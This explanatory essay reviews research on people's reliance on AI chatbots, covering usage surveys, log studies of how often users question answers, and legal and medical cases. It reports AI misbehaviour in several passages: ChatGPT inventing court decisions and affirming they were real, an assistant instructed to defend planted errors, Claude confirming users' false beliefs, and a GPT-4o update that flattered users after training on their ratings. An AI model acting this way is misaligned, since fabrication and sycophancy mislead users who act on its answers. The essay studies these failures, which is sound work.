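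Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells a woman taking warfarin that a painkiller is safe, and she takes it. A log of the conversation would contain her reply, perhaps just "thanks", but not whether she believed the answer or took the pill. In a survey, she might say that she doesn't trust AI with her health, even though she followed its advice. If she bled and her doctor published the case, the report would show that this harm can happen, but not how common it is.

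### How many people use chatbots, and for what

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of more than 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT alone in 2025. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, who include OpenAI researchers and outside economists, used automated tools to sort messages by purpose. About half asked for information or advice, 40% asked ChatGPT to produce something, such as a letter or computer code, and the remaining 11% did neither, such as messages about the user's feelings. By mid-2025, more than 70% of messages were unrelated to paid work, so most users had no colleague or editor to check the answer before they acted on it.

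### High use with low stated trust

Many people use AI regularly without saying they trust it. *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Of these, 66% said they used AI regularly, but only 46% were willing to trust it. At least 20% of respondents, or 30% of regular users, therefore used AI regularly without being willing to trust it. Among employees who used AI at work, 66% said they had relied on its output without evaluating it.

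People may report little trust in AI but still use it because the term covers many kinds of systems. Someone thinking of hiring software or facial recognition may say they distrust AI and still ask a chatbot for recipes. People can also use an advisor they doubt when little is at stake, or when the alternative is slow or expensive.

How much people say they trust machine advisors in general is therefore a poor guide to what they do with a particular answer. The students in Skitka's experiment underestimated their automated aid's accuracy, yet followed most of its wrong directives. Trust ratings did predict behaviour in Srinivasan and Thomason's experiment, but those participants rated one particular AI just before using it again.

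### How often users question an answer

Conversation logs provide more direct evidence of how people respond to answers. Biswas and Lin examined 489,283 chatbot answers, each paired with the user's next message. The answers came from two collections, one of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity conversations that users had shared publicly, and the other of ChatGPT conversations from people who had opted in.

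A language model labelled each reply as checking, challenging or accepting. Checking meant that the user asked for evidence, the grounds of a claim or confirmation, as in "What is your source?" Challenging meant that the user disputed the answer or proposed a different one, and accepting meant that the user carried on without checking or challenging the answer. About three-quarters of the replies responded to a checkable claim or recommendation. In 28.7% of those, the user checked or challenged the answer.

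The remaining 71.3% does not measure over-reliance, because Biswas and Lin did not know which answers were right, and a user who looked up an answer elsewhere, found it correct and carried on would count as accepting it. A human reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of the model's checking and challenging labels but only 81% of its accepting labels, so the model may have missed some checks. People who share their conversations may also differ from other users.

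Biswas and Lin then tested which features of an answer were associated with users checking or challenging it. In the table, a ratio of 1.10 means that if users normally made 10 checks for every 70 acceptances, they made 11 per 70 when the answer had that feature. The ratios are adjusted for topic, model, answer length and how far the conversation had gone.

| Feature of the answer | Checking, relative to accepting | Challenging, relative to accepting |
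|---|---|---|
| Expressed uncertainty | 1.10 | 1.04 |
| Mentioned research, experts or another authority | 1.18 | 1.07 |
| Suggested that the user verify something | 1.23 | 1.24 |
| Included a disclaimer | 1.47 | 1.67 |
| Refused part of the request | 1.83 | 2.09 |

Expressions of doubt made only a small difference here, although they reduced over-reliance in the experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues. Both results can be true because a reader who sees "I'm not sure, but..." may give an answer less weight without writing anything about it. The link with refusals may reflect annoyance, since people who don't get what they asked for have a reason to object.

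These features predicted users' replies only slightly better than chance. The task and the conversation mattered more. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five answers that users could check, users questioned more than 70% of those answers. Conversations that began with a request for technical help were nearly three times as likely to be this sceptical as those that began with a request for help with writing. This may be because a programmer can tell that something is wrong when code fails to run, whereas a false sentence in an essay can look the same as a true one.

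After challenging one answer, users challenged the next 34.6% of the time, compared with 10.1% after accepting one. About three-quarters of this difference remained when Biswas and Lin shuffled the order of replies within each conversation. Most of it therefore reflects differences between conversations, such as a sceptical user or a chatbot that keeps getting things wrong, rather than users becoming suspicious after discovering one error.

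The logged answers also gave users little to check. They mentioned research, experts or some other authority 31.9% of the time, but included a web address only 1.3% of the time. The first figure is probably too high, because a reviewer agreed with only about two-thirds of a small sample of these detections. The second may be too low, because the saved records don't always include the source panels that users saw. Even so, answers often mentioned an authority without giving users a document to open. When experimenters did supply links, as in Kim's experiment, most people didn't open them.

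### Error rates in answers about the news

Whether users question too few answers depends on how many are wrong and which ones they question. In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. For this study, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, serious problems with sources in 31%, and major problems with accuracy in 20%.

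These figures don't give an error rate for everything people ask. News is a hard subject for a model that learned from older text because it changes daily. The 45% includes answers that were correct but had poor sources. The broadcasters also tested free versions of the products, and companies have since replaced many of the models.

Suppose 20 of 100 answers were wrong and users questioned 29 of the 100. They would question about 6 of the wrong answers if they chose at random, and could question all 20 if they recognised the errors. Logs like those of Biswas and Lin are consistent with either case, and researchers would have to check whether the answers were correct to find out which case is closer to what happened.

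### Signs of over-reliance in clicks and keystrokes

One way around this problem is to plant the errors. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, planted errors in an experiment with 77 people, then looked for signs of over-reliance in their mouse and keyboard use. Participants ranked 15 items by their importance for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarised a science article and planned a trip to Copenhagen. An assistant built on GPT-4 gave them plausible errors, such as wrong admission prices, and had instructions to defend the errors if anyone questioned them.

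A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pasting. The researchers used an algorithm to group similar sequences of actions, then compared the groups by how far the planted errors had affected people's final work.

| Task | Less over-reliance | More over-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Trip plan | Pasted text one to three times a minute, sometimes editing it afterwards | Pasted text five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs |
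| Article summary | Read the task before using the assistant, then edited particular passages | Scrolled through the page and pasted long passages near the end |
| Survival ranking | Read the assistant's reply, then ranked the items independently | Returned to the reply for each item |

In the ranking task, a small group paused for a long time before writing to the assistant and sometimes asked it follow-up questions, but still adopted its wrong answers. These people had doubts, but the assistant they questioned had instructions to defend its mistakes.

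Some of the other patterns are less informative than they look. Liu and colleagues measured over-reliance in the trip plan by counting the planted errors left in it. Someone who pastes whole paragraphs will include more errors than someone who writes a short plan, even if both trust the assistant equally. The researchers also told participants to use the assistant and set time limits that made it hard to finish without it.

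Liu and colleagues hope products could use such signs to step in only when a user seems to be over-relying. But a person who pastes a correct paragraph without editing it shows the same signs while saving time. A product that reacted to pasting alone would interrupt both users, so it would also need some indication that the answer might be wrong.

### Conversations in which users hand over judgement

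Sharma and colleagues looked for a more serious form of reliance, in which people let a chatbot decide what is true, what is right or what to do in their own lives. Their data were about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. They call the risk "disempowerment potential" and divide it into three parts:

- **Distorted beliefs:** the chatbot confirms or encourages a false picture of the world, for example by agreeing that a user is the victim of a government plot.
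- **Distorted value judgements:** the user leaves moral questions to the chatbot, such as whether they are a good person.
- **Distorted actions:** the user leaves personal decisions to the chatbot, or has it write messages that ought to express their own values.

One Claude model filtered out conversations where the question hardly arose, such as most requests for code, and another rated the rest from none to severe. Anthropic published these approximate rates in its summary of the paper:

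| | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe ratings were rare, but Sharma and colleagues point out that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would carry a severe risk of distorted beliefs.

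That estimate depends on a very low rate of false alarms. If the model wrongly gave a severe rating to 1 in 2,000 harmless conversations, those mistakes would account for about two-thirds of the severe ratings for distorted beliefs. In tests, the model's ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time. The scale has four levels, so the model could still confuse moderate with severe, and the researchers warn against treating their rates as precise.

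The risk was concentrated in personal subjects. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe rating, compared with fewer than 1% of those about software. Users usually took an active part, asking questions such as "am I wrong?" and "what should I do?" In the most common pattern for distorted beliefs, a user looked for confirmation, Claude gave it, and the user built on it. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) studies such conversations, following media reports of users who developed delusions or harmed themselves.

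Sharma and colleagues accept that asking a chatbot what to do is not in itself a harm, so they also looked for signs that users had acted on a false belief or against their own values. They found the first in 0.048% of the 1.5 million conversations (about 720) and the second in 0.018% (about 270). Some users sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted, then came back and wrote that they regretted it or that "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues regard these rates as minimums, because most people who regret a message have no reason to go back and tell the chatbot.

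About 1 in 2,500 conversations contained signs of severe dependence, such as a user who said they couldn't get through the day without Claude. Some users asked whether to shower or eat first. These are the clearest descriptions of dependence in any of the records, but each comes from a single conversation, so it can't show whether the person had once managed alone. About a quarter of the users with moderate or severe signs of dependence seemed to have nobody else to turn to. They may have withdrawn from other people because they used Claude, or turned to Claude because they were already alone.

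### What users thought of these conversations

Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 Claude conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three distortions got a higher share of thumbs up than average. Users may have enjoyed agreement and flattery, as participants did in Cheng's experiments, or they may have been pleased to get good help, for example with writing a difficult message.

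Users gave below-average ratings when they seemed to have acted against their values, but this is almost inevitable because the researchers often identified these cases by users' expressions of regret. It is more informative that users who had come to believe something false gave above-average ratings, even when they appeared to have acted on the belief. A company that relied on ratings to find its chatbot's mistakes would therefore miss the ones that users believed.

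The share of rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk rose over the year. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards those subjects can't fully explain the increase. But the people who choose to rate conversations may have changed, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems. Complaints about simple mistakes may also have become a smaller part of the sample as models made fewer of them.

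### Invented cases in court

Lawyers' use of chatbots has produced some of the best-documented failures, because courts publish their decisions. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, lawyers for an injured airline passenger submitted a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. The airline's lawyers could not find the decisions, and the judge fined the passenger's lawyers $5,000.

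Checking failed at several points. The lawyer who did the research asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases existed, and it answered that the case was real. A second lawyer signed the brief without looking up the citations. When the court asked for copies of the decisions, the lawyers submitted text that ChatGPT had also produced.

Looking up a citation in a legal database takes a few minutes, and a mistake can damage a lawyer's career. If people weigh effort against benefit, as Vasconcelos and colleagues propose, they should check in this situation. But the lawyer told the court he hadn't realised that ChatGPT could invent cases, so he would have seen little benefit in checking.

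The problem continued after this case, and by late 2025 a public database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin listed more than 500 court cases worldwide involving material that AI had invented. Blanchard and colleagues observe that courts have treated false citations as a professional's failure to check, not as excusable errors by a tool. The database's count can't be used to estimate how often lawyers make this mistake, because it leaves out errors nobody noticed and doesn't include the total number of AI-assisted filings. Courts are also more likely to discover an invented reference than someone getting advice about a diet, because opposing lawyers have a strong reason to look for one.

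Customers may be in a different position from lawyers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for wrong information from its website's chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the same site. It rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate entity. The traveller could have checked the chatbot's answer, but it is hard to call it unreasonable that he didn't, since the advice came from the company that set the rules.

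### A man who replaced salt with bromide

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet after reading about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride). After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced the salt with sodium bromide, which he bought online and ate for three months. He went to hospital believing that his neighbour was poisoning him, and developed hallucinations. Doctors diagnosed bromide poisoning, and he recovered with treatment.

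The doctors never saw his conversation with ChatGPT, so nobody can be sure what answers he got. When they asked an older version of ChatGPT what could replace chloride, the reply included bromide and a note that the context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know.

If the man received a similar reply, it may have been accurate for another purpose, such as cleaning. The mistake would then have been applying it to food, which he may not have mentioned and the chatbot may not have asked about. He needed to check whether bromide was safe to eat, but checking the chemistry would only have confirmed that it can replace chloride in some uses. A doctor or pharmacist would probably have asked what the substance was for, but he could buy it without speaking to either. The harm also took months to appear, which gave him time to conclude that the advice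 was working.

One case can't show whether chatbots make people's medical decisions worse on average. Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment by Bean and colleagues in which members of the public used language models to work out what was wrong in ten medical scenarios and what to do about it. The participants did no better than people using their ordinary resources, and worse than the models did alone. The bromide case is similar in one respect, in that a model may have the knowledge a person needs, yet the person may leave out an important fact or miss the useful part of the reply.

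### An update that agreed too much

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon posted examples of it praising bad ideas and agreeing with almost anything they wrote. Researchers call a model's tendency to flatter or agree with its users "sycophancy". OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, and in May it published an account of the failure, *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*.

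According to OpenAI, the update had done well in its standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release tests included none specifically for sycophancy, and the company released the update. It later called this the wrong decision. It also thought that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the signals that had kept sycophancy in check.

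The company had checked the model partly by asking whether users were satisfied, which is a poor way to find errors that please them. Sharma and colleagues later found the same weakness in the ratings of Claude. Individual users could not easily notice the problem either, because someone who received praise for a business plan had no way of knowing that the model praised other people's bad plans just as warmly. The pattern became obvious only when many users compared their conversations in public. OpenAI has not established how many people acted on the model's advice during those few days, and it could not do so from conversation logs alone.
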